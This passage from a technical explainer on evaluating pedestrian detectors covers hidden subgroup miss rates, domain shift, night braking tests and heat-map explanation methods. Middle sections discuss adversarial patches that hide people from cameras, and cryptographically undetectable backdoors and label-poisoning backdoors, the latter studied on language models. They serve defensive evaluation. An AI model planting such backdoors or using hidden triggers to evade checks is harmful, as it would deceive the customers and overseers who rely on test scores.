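If 2% of the people in a test set are children and the detector misses 40% of them, while it misses 5% of everyone else, its total miss rate is

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.7%.

Without the extra misses among children, the total miss rate would be 5.0%, which is 0.7 points lower. That difference is only half the margin of error for a test with 1,000 people. The total can also improve while the detector misses more children. If an update lowers the miss rate for adults to 4% but doubles it for children to 80%, the total falls from 5.7% to 5.5%.

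Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, found a gap of this kind in real detectors. Two people labelled the apparent age and gender of pedestrians in four sets of street images, and an arbitrator helped to settle disagreements. They only labelled people who were at least 50 pixels tall and hardly hidden. The researchers then ran eight deep detectors on the images, four of them general and four built for pedestrians. These are the miss rates in per cent:

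| Detector | Type | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | general | 12.6 | 42.5 |
| RetinaNet | general | 14.4 | 44.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | general | 5.2 | 26.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN | general | 5.1 | 26.6 |
| ALFNet | pedestrian | 36.6 | 53.5 |
| CSP | pedestrian | 37.7 | 50.4 |
| MGAN | pedestrian | 33.6 | 46.5 |
| PRNet | pedestrian | 44.7 | 61.3 |
| Average | | 23.8 | 43.9 |

On average, the detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. The study reports this as "20.14% higher", but the relative increase is 85%. The two detectors that missed the fewest adults missed children about five times as often as adults. The table is a poor guide to which detector is best, because it leaves out false alarms. The comparison between adults and children is fairer, because each detector applied the same threshold to both.

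Only 591 of the 20,115 age labels (2.9%) were for children. Because so few were children, their extra misses raise the overall miss rate by just 0.6 points, and someone who looked only at that rate would hardly notice them.

The miss rate for children was significantly higher in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results out of 32. The 32 results are not independent, because all eight detectors were tested on the same children, but the gap appears in all four datasets.

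It is less clear why the detectors miss children more often. Li and colleagues suggest that size is the cause, because the boxes around children were never more than 400 pixels tall or 200 wide, and neither were the boxes around the people the detectors missed. But children also have different proportions and postures, and are rare in the training photographs. To separate these explanations, one would have to compare children with adults whose boxes are equally tall. Brandão had already found that the 24 best of 33 detection methods all missed children more often than adults, and only two of the 33 were deep networks. Deep learning therefore can't be the only cause, though his test set had just 589 boxes, 7% of them around children.

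Other gaps showed up only under certain conditions. The detectors in the Li study missed men and women almost equally often by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. The average gap for skin tone was only 0.44 percentage points, partly because gaps in opposite directions offset each other. Three of the four general detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2.2 to 3.9 points, while three of the pedestrian detectors missed dark-skinned people slightly but not significantly more often.

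### Posture and hidden legs

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* covers 194,909 people from the EuroCity Persons collection of street images. The annotations mark 17 points on each body, such as the knees and elbows, and record whether each point is hidden. A program used these annotations to work out whether a person's legs were together and whether their elbows were straight. The study then compared miss rates for eight detectors.

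At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was on average 21.1 points higher when a lower-body joint was hidden, 12.2 points higher for an upper-body joint, and 4.7 points higher for a joint in the head. On a street, parked cars often hide a person's legs but leave the head visible. The figures do not measure the effect of each joint separately, since an object that hides an ankle usually hides the knee as well.

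Posture mattered less. The detectors' miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or knees bent. For people seen from the side, it was 6.3 points higher than for people seen from behind and 3.0 points higher than for people facing the camera. The woman crossing the street in front of the white van is seen from the side, as are most people who step into a car's path.

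The detectors also missed people with straight elbows 4.9 percentage points more often than people with a bent elbow, although straight elbows were three times as common in the images. So a detector can do badly even on a common group. Distance does not explain the posture gaps either, because all of them kept the same direction and changed little when the researchers left out everyone shorter than 110 pixels.

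Gaps between groups also depend on the threshold. For the largest YOLOv12 model in the study, the gap between people with legs together and people with legs apart grew from 4.6 points at a threshold of 0 to 15.7 points at 0.75. An engineer who raises the threshold to reduce false alarms may therefore widen a gap without seeing it in the overall result.

The "reasonable" scores leave out the people who are hardest to see. Hasan and colleagues list a log-average miss rate for the detector CSP of 5.0% on the "reasonable" part of Caltech and 46.6% on people who are between 20% and 65% visible.

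Reporting results by group solves part of the problem, but someone has to think of each group and label it. The groups also shrink quickly as conditions combine. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups such as age bands. The night-time EuroCity images in the Li study contain 68 labelled children. Even if a detector found all of them, the upper limit on its miss rate for such children would be 4.4%. A test limited to children seen from the side at night with hidden legs would include even fewer children.

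### Moving the detector to another city

So far, the test images have come from the same kind of source as the people the engineer cares about. Hasan and colleagues tested what happens when they do not. They trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another. CityPersons, which comes from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, has 19,238 different people in its training images, 15 times as many as Caltech. The numbers are log-average miss rates in per cent, on people who are reasonably large and visible:

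| Detector | Trained on Caltech, tested on Caltech | Trained on Caltech, tested on CityPersons | Trained on CityPersons, tested on CityPersons | Trained on CityPersons, tested on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 4.1 | 41.4 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| CSP | 5.0 | 43.7 | 11.0 | 12.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7 | 40.8 | 16.4 | 11.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2 | 36.5 | 11.2 | 8.8 |

BGCNet, a pedestrian detector trained on Caltech's Los Angeles images, had an error rate of 4.1% on Caltech and 41.4% on CityPersons, which contains European images. Part of this increase arises because CityPersons is a harder test. It is fairer to compare results on the same test images. On CityPersons, BGCNet's error rate was 8.8% when it was trained there and 41.4% when it was trained on Caltech. The difference was smaller on Caltech, where the error rate rose from 4.1% to 10.2% when BGCNet was trained on CityPersons instead.

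The ranking of the detectors also changed. BGCNet and Cascade R-CNN, a general detector, used the same type of backbone in this comparison. BGCNet did better whenever the training and test images came from the same dataset, but Cascade R-CNN did better whenever they came from different ones. Someone choosing between them by their scores on test images from the training dataset would have picked the one that did worse on other datasets. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), a follow-up study, also found that general detectors usually handled a new dataset better.

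Hasan and colleagues blame two things, one of which is training data with too few people and too little variety. Cascade R-CNN scored 3.4% on Caltech after training on CrowdHuman, a varied collection of web photographs, which was better than its 6.2% after training on Caltech itself. On CityPersons, however, it did worse after training on CrowdHuman (15.1%) than after training on CityPersons (11.2%).

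The other suspected cause is that engineers tune pedestrian detectors to one dataset, for example by fixing the box shapes in advance. The evidence for this is mixed. The researchers trained Faster R-CNN with and without such adjustments. After training on CityPersons, the adjusted version did better on CityPersons (15.4% against 24.1%) but worse on Caltech (21.1% against 17.6%), as expected if such tuning is a cause. After training on Caltech, it did better on both datasets.

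### Why the home test rewards shortcuts

A shortcut is a regularity that helps a detector find people in one collection of photographs but fails elsewhere. For example, one hypothetical detector uses only body shape and misses 8% of people in every setting. Another also uses pavement under the feet as evidence, and misses 3% of people on pavement and 40% of people elsewhere.

The first detector misses 8% of people, whether or not they are on a pavement. The second relies on the pavement as a cue, and misses 3% of people on a pavement and 40% of people elsewhere. In a city where 95% of the people photographed are on a pavement, the second detector misses 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 40% = 4.9% of them, so training on these photographs favours it over the first. The test photographs come from the same city and have the same proportion of people on pavements, so the test also favours the second detector.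 On roads where only half the people are on a pavement, the second detector misses 21.5% and the first still misses 8%.

More photographs from the same city would make the 4.9% estimate more precise but would not expose the detector's reliance on pavements. A test can expose it by breaking the correlation between people and pavements, or by reporting results for people in the road separately. Either requires someone to suspect that pavements matter, or to choose aSuitable second dataset by luck.

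The results of Hasan and colleagues are what one would expect if the detectors had learned shortcuts, but do not identify any. Different cameras, box sizes or clothing could also explain some of the losses.

### A dummy in reflective clothing

Complete cars can fail in the same way when a test departs from the standard one. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small SUVs for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that rates cars. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy crossing the road in the dark. The researchers varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on its limbs and joints. The strips let human drivers recognise a person's movements.

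The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 runs. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination. These are the figures with dipped headlights and the street lighting that the US government recommends for crossings:

| Car | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
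|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the strips, neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed under any lighting. The Honda had earned "advanced", the second-highest grade, in the standard IIHS night test, where the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey suggest that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design systems too narrowly. The standard tests can still reveal weak systems. When IIHS (2026) first applied its crash-avoidance tests to cargo vans and work pickups, marginal and poor ratings were common.

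These experiments tested whole braking systems, and the detector is only one part of such a system. All three cars had cameras, two also had radar, and software had to decide when to brake. When a car failed to slow down, the detector may have missed the dummy in the image, or the software may have discounted the detection. Kidd and Spivey think the strips may have broken up the human shape, but they could not establish the cause. They also ran at most three trials per condition and did no significance tests. The complete lack of response to the strips is more convincing than the smaller differences, such as the Honda braking less for white clothing in brighter light.

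The same researchers cite a similar weakness on real roads. Braking systems that detect pedestrians reduce the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% on average, but earlier research found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness.

### Average error and worst-case error

Reflective strips appear on ordinary clothing, so a more varied test set could include them. A targeted weakness is a failure triggered by a specific pattern that someone designed or planted and that ordinary images almost never contain. Describing it requires a different measure of error.

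For an image x with one person in it, let miss(x) be 1 if the detector misses the person and 0 if it finds them. The average error is the mean of miss(x) over images from the source. For the worst-case error, one first chooses a set S of allowed changes, such as repainting a small patch of the image. An image then counts as a failure if even one change in S makes the detector miss the person:

- average error = mean over x of miss(x)
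- worst-case error = mean over x of the maximum, over s in S, of miss(x changed by s)

If S includes leaving the image unchanged, the worst-case error is at least as high as the average error, and it can be far higher. For the street photograph, S could contain every colouring of one 50 × 50 pixel patch beside the woman. The patch has 2,500 pixels with three colour values each, and each value has 256 settings, so there are 256⁷⁵⁰⁰ possible patches, or about 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰.

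Suppose that only one patch in 10^100 makes the detector miss her. More than 10^17,900 patches are still harmful, so the worst-case error on this photograph is 1. But someone who tried a billion random patches every second for the age of the universe would have less than one chance in 10^73 of hitting a harmful one. By the rule of three, a clean result on 3,000 random patches shows that fewer than about 0.1% of patches are harmful, but this gives no assurance against someone who is deliberately searching for one.

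A deliberate search can find detector failures that random images don't reveal, because the results of each attempt can guide the next. Researchers have shown that specially designed patterns can hide people from detectors.

Which measure matters depends on whether anyone is trying to fool the detector. If nobody is, safety depends on the average error, and a patch that never occurs does no harm. But a burglar who wants to walk past a surveillance camera has a reason to look for such a patch, and its rarity in ordinary images only makes the problem harder for the camera's owner to notice.

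### Weaknesses planted by the trainer

A company that buys a detector also faces the risk that whoever trained it may have planted a trojan, a failure that a particular trigger in the image sets off. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) investigates whether a customer could find out. In its example, a bank pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is accurate on applications the bank held back for testing, but the company has a secret key that shows how to alter any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

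Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which differ in how much the customer can inspect.

If the customer can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, a dishonest trainer can plant such a trojan whatever the training method. Without the key, no efficient algorithm, meaning one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows, can find even one input on which the altered classifier and the original differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography relies on this unproven assumption. If it holds, the altered classifier would score practically the same as the original on any test set the customer could assemble. Seeing some altered inputs would not help the customer produce new ones.

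If the customer also has all the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple networks with one hidden layer of random weights. For one type, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. For a ReLU network, it assumes that sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern involving only a few of many variables in noisy data, is hard. Under these assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered network from an honestly trained one. This trojan has a drawback for the trainer, however, because anyone who learns the key from one altered input can use it on all others.

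Both results concern classifiers, not detectors. The result for customers who see only outputs depends little on the kind of network, so a version for detectors seems plausible, but the theorem does not prove it. The result for customers who see everything does not carry over to a detector such as YOLO26, which has many layers, all of them trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call this second result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a trojan could survive further training. The theorems show that a good test score cannot rule out a trojan if the trainer is dishonest, but they do not show that any detector on sale contains one.

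A customer can partly defend against a trojan without finding it. The trainer could prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data, but for the second kind of trojan the customer would also have to check the random numbers used in training. The customer could also run the classifier on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this limits the effect of changes to the input up to a chosen size. A trainer who knows that size can plant a trojan that uses larger changes, and adding more noise to guard against them makes the classifier less accurate.

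### Adding such images to the test set

Engineers can search for harmful patterns themselves and add them to the test set. Each pattern that makes the detector fail is a proven weakness, and training on such images may make the detector more resistant. But passing the enlarged test only shows that the detector withstands the patterns in it. The rule of three does not extend this result to other patterns, because it requires test cases drawn at random from the source of future cases, and an attacker does not pick patterns at random from the engineers' collection.

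A failed search is also hard to interpret. The detector may have no weakness of that kind, or the search may have stopped too early or looked at the wrong kind of pattern. The trojans of Goldwasser and colleagues are an extreme case, because the weakness exists but no efficient search can find it without the key.

Some trojans cannot be hidden this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence training only through the labels of the examples they add to the training data. These examples have to teach the network to recognise the trigger. If training can learn this from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number can run the same training and learn to recognise the trigger too. The attacker cannot use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard to learn. This does not contradict the theorems of Goldwasser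 and colleagues, in which the trainer can manipulate the random numbers or add to the network directly.

Kaneko's proof does not depend on the type of network, but the experiments tested only four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, not detectors. The proof also assumes that the defender already has inputs labelled by whether they contain the trigger. An ordinary test set is unlikely to include inputs with the trigger, so the defender has to get them from a successful search or a past attack.

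Researchers can measure how well a search tool works by planting trojans in networks and running the tool on them. Runtime monitors may catch some failures while the detector is in use. Neither method can show that no harmful pattern remains. To show that, the engineer would need a certificate, which is a proof covering every pattern in a stated set, including the 10^18,000 possible patches beside the woman in the street.

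## Heat maps: which parts of the image a detection depends on

When the detector fails on a test photograph, an engineer still has to work out what in the photograph caused the failure. The usual tool is a heat map, a picture that scores each region of the image by its contribution to one detection. For the woman crossing in front of the white van, the map might show high scores over her head and shoulders and low scores over the van. Contribution is measured against a replacement, such as black or grey, and a region contributes if the output would change when the replacement took its place.

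Most methods for making heat maps come from work on image classifiers, which give one score per category for the whole image. A detector is harder to explain because it produces thousands of candidate boxes, each with a position as well as a class. The engineer has to choose a box and decide whether to explain why the detector called it a person or why it put the left edge where it did. A method that hides part of the image also needs a rule for matching new boxes to the old one, because the boxes shift and a neighbouring candidate may replace the original.

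### Following the gradient

One family of methods uses gradients. The gradient lists, for each pixel value, how steeply the score rises when that value increases slightly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the weakness of this with a network that has one input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so a plain gradient assigns the input no importance, although the output would be 0 if x were 0. The same may happen when a detector's confidence score for a person is already so high that small changes to the image don't affect it.

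Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and fades it gradually into the photograph x. The contribution of pixel value i is its total change multiplied by the average slope along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

F is the score to explain, and α runs from 0 (black) to 1 (the photograph). In the example, as the input goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. They also depend only on the function the network computes, so rescaling or reordering its channels does not alter the map.

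However, the contributions depend on the baseline. If the baseline is black, a pixel that is black in the photograph has xᵢ = x′ᵢ and gets a contribution of zero, even if the detection depends on it. The woman's dark coat would therefore receive little credit.

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to derive integrated gradients from basic requirements instead of judging maps by eye. Other researchers found counterexamples to their claims that it was the only suitable method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four corrected sets of requirements that only integrated gradients satisfies. The choice of requirements is still partly a matter of taste. If a score equals the smaller of two inputs, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the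 first. Shapley–Shubik, a rival method from economics, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

To apply such methods to detectors, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2022), in *DExT*, make five maps per detection, one for the class and one for each of the four box coordinates. Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, also explain one number of one box at a time, but they compute the gradient at an inner layer of the network instead of at the pixels:

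H = ReLU( Σₖ Φ(∂Y/∂Aₖ) ∘ Aₖ ).

Y is the number to explain, such as the woman's class score, and Aₖ is the feature map of unit k. The symbol ∘ means multiplying the two grids position by position, and Φ is a slight blur that reduces noise. The final ReLU keeps only the regions that push Y up.

ODAM ties the map to one person by multiplying a unit's value at each position by the slope there. Suppose a unit has the value 5 at the woman's head and also at the head of a man further along the street. The slope of her score is 0.2 at her head and 0 at his. Ignoring the blur, ODAM gives her head 5 × 0.2 = 1 and his 0. Grad-CAM, a widely used method for classifiers, first averages the slope over the whole feature map. If these were the only two positions, the average would be 0.1 and both heads would get 0.5. In a test with crowded scenes, people correctly identified which person a map explained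 94.0% of the time with ODAM and 14.2% with Grad-CAM.

ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per detection. Its class maps tend to highlight the area near the middle of an object, and its coordinate maps follow the object's extent. Zhao and Chan noticed that different detectors relied on different regions of the same object, even when all of them detected it with high confidence.

### Hiding parts of the image

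Gradient methods need access to the network's inner workings. Petsiuk and colleagues devised D-RISE, which needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. It works as follows:

1. Generate about 5,000 random masks. Each starts as a 16 × 16 grid in which every cell has a 50% chance of being visible. The program enlarges the grid to the size of the image, which softens its edges, and shifts it by a random amount.
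2. Run the detector on the photograph under each mask.
3. In each masked photograph, find the candidate box most similar to the original detection and record its similarity.
4. Add up all the masks, each multiplied by its similarity.

The similarity is a product of three numbers:

similarity = overlap × class similarity × objectness.

Overlap is the IoU of the two boxes. Class similarity is the cosine of the angle between their lists of class probabilities, which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. If a detector produces no objectness score, that factor is left out. A candidate with an overlap of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.95 scores 0.68. Because the factors are multiplied, a box in the wrong place scores low even if its class is right.

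Here is a toy run with four masks, in which each pixel is visible half the time:

| Mask | Woman's head | Background | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | visible | visible | 0.9 |
| 2 | visible | hidden | 0.7 |
| 3 | hidden | visible | 0.1 |
| 4 | hidden | hidden | 0.0 |

The head pixels are visible in the runs that score 0.9 and 0.7, so they get the average, 0.8. The background pixels are visible in the runs that score 0.9 and 0.1, so they get 0.5. D-RISE adds the scores instead of averaging them, which gives 1.6 and 1.0, but this only changes the scale.

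Revealing the head raises the average similarity from 0.05 to 0.8, while revealing the background raises it from 0.35 to 0.5, so the background matters less than half as much as the head. The scores of 0.8 and 0.5 make the difference look smaller because, with many masks, even a region with no influence would score about 0.425, the average over all four runs.

Petsiuk and colleagues averaged such maps over all detections of each COCO class. For people, the upper body was the warmest part. For sinks, the maps were warm above the box, where the tap usually is. The annotators had not counted the tap as part of the sink, so this is an example of context reliance, the use of evidence outside the object's box.

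D-RISE works poorly on detectors with only one class. On CrowdHuman, where every annotated object is a person, Zhao and Chan found that the hottest point of the D-RISE map lay inside the right person's box in only 1.5% of cases, against 95.5% for ODAM. On COCO, the figures were 82.6% and 91.9%. They attribute this to the class probabilities, which carry less information when there are few classes. If each box has a single class probability, the cosine in the D-RISE formula is 1 whatever that probability is, so a box with 1% confidence counts as much as one with 99%. If there is also no objectness score, the result depends only on overlap, and among thousands of candidate boxes one will nearly always overlap the person. An engineer using D-RISE on such a detector would need to include the confidence score in the formula.

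### Explaining a person the detector missed

D-RISE also works on boxes that the detector did not produce, so an engineer can use it to investigate a miss. The engineer enters the annotated box, sets the probability of "person" to 1 and of every other class to 0, and runs the masks as before. The map then shows which regions help the detector produce a candidate resembling that box.

Petsiuk and colleagues made a heat map for a backpack that a detector had missed, and the map was warm over the straps. They suggest that in such cases the network has found useful evidence and the failure probably occurs later, for example when non-maximum suppression deletes the box. If no part of the map stands out, the network may never have learned the features it needed. If the detector missed a man half hidden behind the woman, a warm patch over his head would be a reason to check whether the program had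 deleted his box as a duplicate of hers.

Gradient methods can make heat maps for at least some objects that a detector misses. Padmanabhan and colleagues did this for partly trained detectors that did not yet report an object, by starting from the raw output that later became its box. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that gradient methods cannot do this because a missed object gives them no output to start from.

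### Deletion and insertion tests

A plausible heat map may still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not match what the network computes. A deletion test erases pixels from warmest to coldest and records the detector's score. If the map is faithful, the score should drop early, leaving a small area under the score curve. An insertion test starts from an empty image and adds the warmest pixels first, so a larger area indicates a more faithful map.

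In the toy run, deleting the head first lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1 and then to 0. If the head and the background each fill half the image, the area under this curve is 0.275. Deleting the background first lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7 and then to 0, which gives an area of 0.575. The map that ranks the head first is more faithful because its area is smaller.

Researchers also use a pointing game, which checks whether the warmest point on the map lies on the object. If the detector relies on context, an unfaithful map can score higher than a faithful one. For example, a faithful map of the sink detector may be warmest on the tap, and would then fail the test.

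Deletion scores are hard to compare between studies. For D-RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.044, while Zhao and Chan report 73.35 out of 100, about 17 times as high. The two studies used different detectors, and the first measured similarity while the second measured confidence. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for detectors, found that such differences ruled out a precise and fair comparison. In Zhao and Chan's experiment, ODAM barely beat D-RISE on deletion (72.68 against 73.35) but clearly beat it on insertion (50.33 against 43.35).

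Erasing pixels also creates images unlike any the network saw in training, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may fall for that reason alone. The choice of replacement also matters. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) tested RISE, the classifier method on which D-RISE builds, with three ways of altering the pixels. RISE's combined score (insertion minus deletion) was 0.266 with the first, 0.267 with the second and 0.198 with the third.

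*Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) ran D-RISE on the detector YOLOv8s with two datasets, PIE and JAAD. The deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 with the detector's confidence, so comparing the scores of maps for confident and doubtful detections largely measures confidence. In the middle of the confidence range, the scores differed between the two datasets even when confidence was similar, so good scores on one dataset do not show that the maps are reliable on another.

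A single score can also conflate a box's class and position. *EIVE* (2026), which explains transformer-based detectors, measures how deletion and insertion affect each separately, including on street scenes.

### Regions that matter together

Imagine two detectors. One finds the woman if either her head or her legs are visible, and the other only if both are. Each scores 0.9 when it finds her and 0 otherwise. With random masks, D-RISE gives these averages:

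| | Head | Legs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.675 |
| Both are needed | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.225 |

Programs usually rescale a map to run from 0 to 1 before displaying it, which makes the two maps look identical, even though only the second detector misses the woman if a parked car hides her legs. Hiding one region at a time does not solve the problem either. Hiding only the head or only the legs changes nothing for the first detector, so both regions would appear irrelevant.

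Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024), in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*, measure such effects by an interaction, which is the contribution of two regions together minus the contributions each makes without the other. In the example, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.9 if either region is enough, and 0.9 − 0 − 0 = 0.9 if both are needed.

Computing this for every combination of regions would take far too long, so the VX-CODE method builds up an image step by step. It divides the photograph into patches, starts with an empty image and inserts the patch that brings the detector's output closest to the original detection. At each later step, it adds the patch that helps most in combination with those already in place. The heat map shows the patches inserted earliest in the warmest colours.

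This can go wrong at the first step if no single patch has any effect, as with the detector that needs both head and legs. VX-CODE can therefore also try patches in pairs. With 100 patches, the first step has 4,950 possible pairs, but VX-CODE can save time by pairing only the 30 patches that do best individually, which leaves 435 pairs.

When a detector classified a dog in one photograph as a bird, VX-CODE marked both the dog and the sky behind it, whereas ODAM marked mainly the dog's body. Yamauchi and colleagues report that VX-CODE's insertion and deletion scores are up to about 19% better than those of earlier methods. Part of this gain comes from the method's design, because VX-CODE chooses each patch to raise the detection score, which is very close to what the insertion test measures.

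### Maps that barely depend on the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a more basic check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. They tested this on image classifiers in two ways. First, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. Second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with the original network's.

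Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero as it carries the gradient back through each ReLU, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of the contributions changed almost at once, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph with several blocks of layers randomised. The formula multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the outline of the photograph appears in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

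D-RISE passed a similar test by Petsiuk and colleagues, in which random weights produced unintelligible maps. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended the tests to three detectors and four gradient methods: guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, and a version of each that averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. They judged 15 detections by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map from the randomised detector still traced edges or still highlighted only the detected object. A higher score means that the map responded more to the loss of the trained weights:

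| Detector | Guided backpropagation (both versions) | Integrated gradients (both versions) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation depends more on the detector than on the method. The evidence for this is weak, because the scores rest on visual judgement of only fifteen detections. All the methods passed under an automatic measure of image similarity. EfficientDet-D0 also contains no ReLUs, which reduces guided backpropagation to the plain gradient, so its high score may reflect a change of method as much as a better detector. A different detector, SSD, did best in the same team's earlier deletion and insertion tests.

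Work on classifiers suggests the opposite. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared four types of network, first using an explanation method suited to each, and the deletion scores ranged from 0.221 to 0.544. When it used RISE on all four, the scores ranged only from 0.091 to 0.130, so most of the original difference came from the explanation methods, not the networks.

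Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results of randomisation tests depend partly on the choice of images. If a photograph shows one centred object on a plain background, even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object, so correct maps of the trained and untrained networks would look much the same. They built tasks without this overlap. In one, each image put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the right label. Guided backpropagation passed the randomisation test on this task because it marked the espresso for the trained network but both halves for the random one.

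Yona and Greenfeld's experiments were small, but they weaken the case for rejecting a method because it fails the original test. Both methods they compared passed the redesigned test, which also makes a pass less informative. Street photographs usually contain several objects, so they are more like the images in the espresso task than a photograph of a centred bird, but Yona and Greenfeld did not test detectors.

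### A proof about attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some heat maps are unreliable for the questions people use them to answer. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method. If a score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, a linear method gives each input the contribution its own term would get alone.

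The idea is easy to see with one input that rises from a baseline of 0 to 2. Consider three functions:

- the first rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat
- the second rises steadily to 1 at x = 2
- the third rises to 1.5 at x = 1 and then falls to 1 at x = 2

All three outputs go from 0 to 1, so by completeness the contribution is 1 in each case. But a slight increase in x just below 2 leaves the first output unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third, so we cannot infer from the contribution how the output responds to such a change.

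Bilodeau and colleagues show that this also happens with many inputs. If the range of possible models is rich enough, as it usually is for neural networks, then for any contribution and any behaviour near the image, some model has both. Suppose someone uses the map to decide whether a score responds to a certain pixel. Under any rule, the worst-case chance of recognising a pixel that matters plus the worst-case chance of recognising a pixel that doesn't matter is at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

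This is a worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested them on image classifiers, where integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing, as did plain gradients and two other methods outside the theorem. These experiments altered single pixels, and questions about whole regions may be easier to answer. The proof concerns functions in general, so it would also apply to the class score of one detector box. It does not cover D-RISE or ODAM, whose maps do not add up to a change in the score, but that is not evidence that they are reliable.

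*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof about correlated inputs. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, one accurate model may rely mostly on the first and an equally accurate model on the second. No single complete ranking of the inputs can then be faithful to both models. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so an engineer who retrains a detector should not assume that the old maps still apply.

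Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead stating the question precisely and then running the model many times. To find out whether a detector relies on pavements, one would replace the pavement in many photographs and count how many people the detector then misses.

### Legs seen from a drone and seals on ice

Galdi and Giot, in *Semantically Grounded Explainability for Pedestrian Detection Using Anatomical Proportions and Grid-Based Visualization*, combined heat maps with this kind of direct test. Their detector, trained on CrowdHuman, looked for people in drone footage of university campuses. They made the maps with Ablation-CAM, which switches off one unit at a time and gives more weight to units whose loss lowers the score more. On average, the maps were warmest on the legs. The researchers then painted over parts of each person with the part's average colour and measured AP again:

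| Part painted over | AP (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 86.5 |
| Head (top eighth) | 82.0 |
| Legs (bottom quarter) | 79.8 |
| Lower half | 68.4 |
| Upper half | 35.3 |

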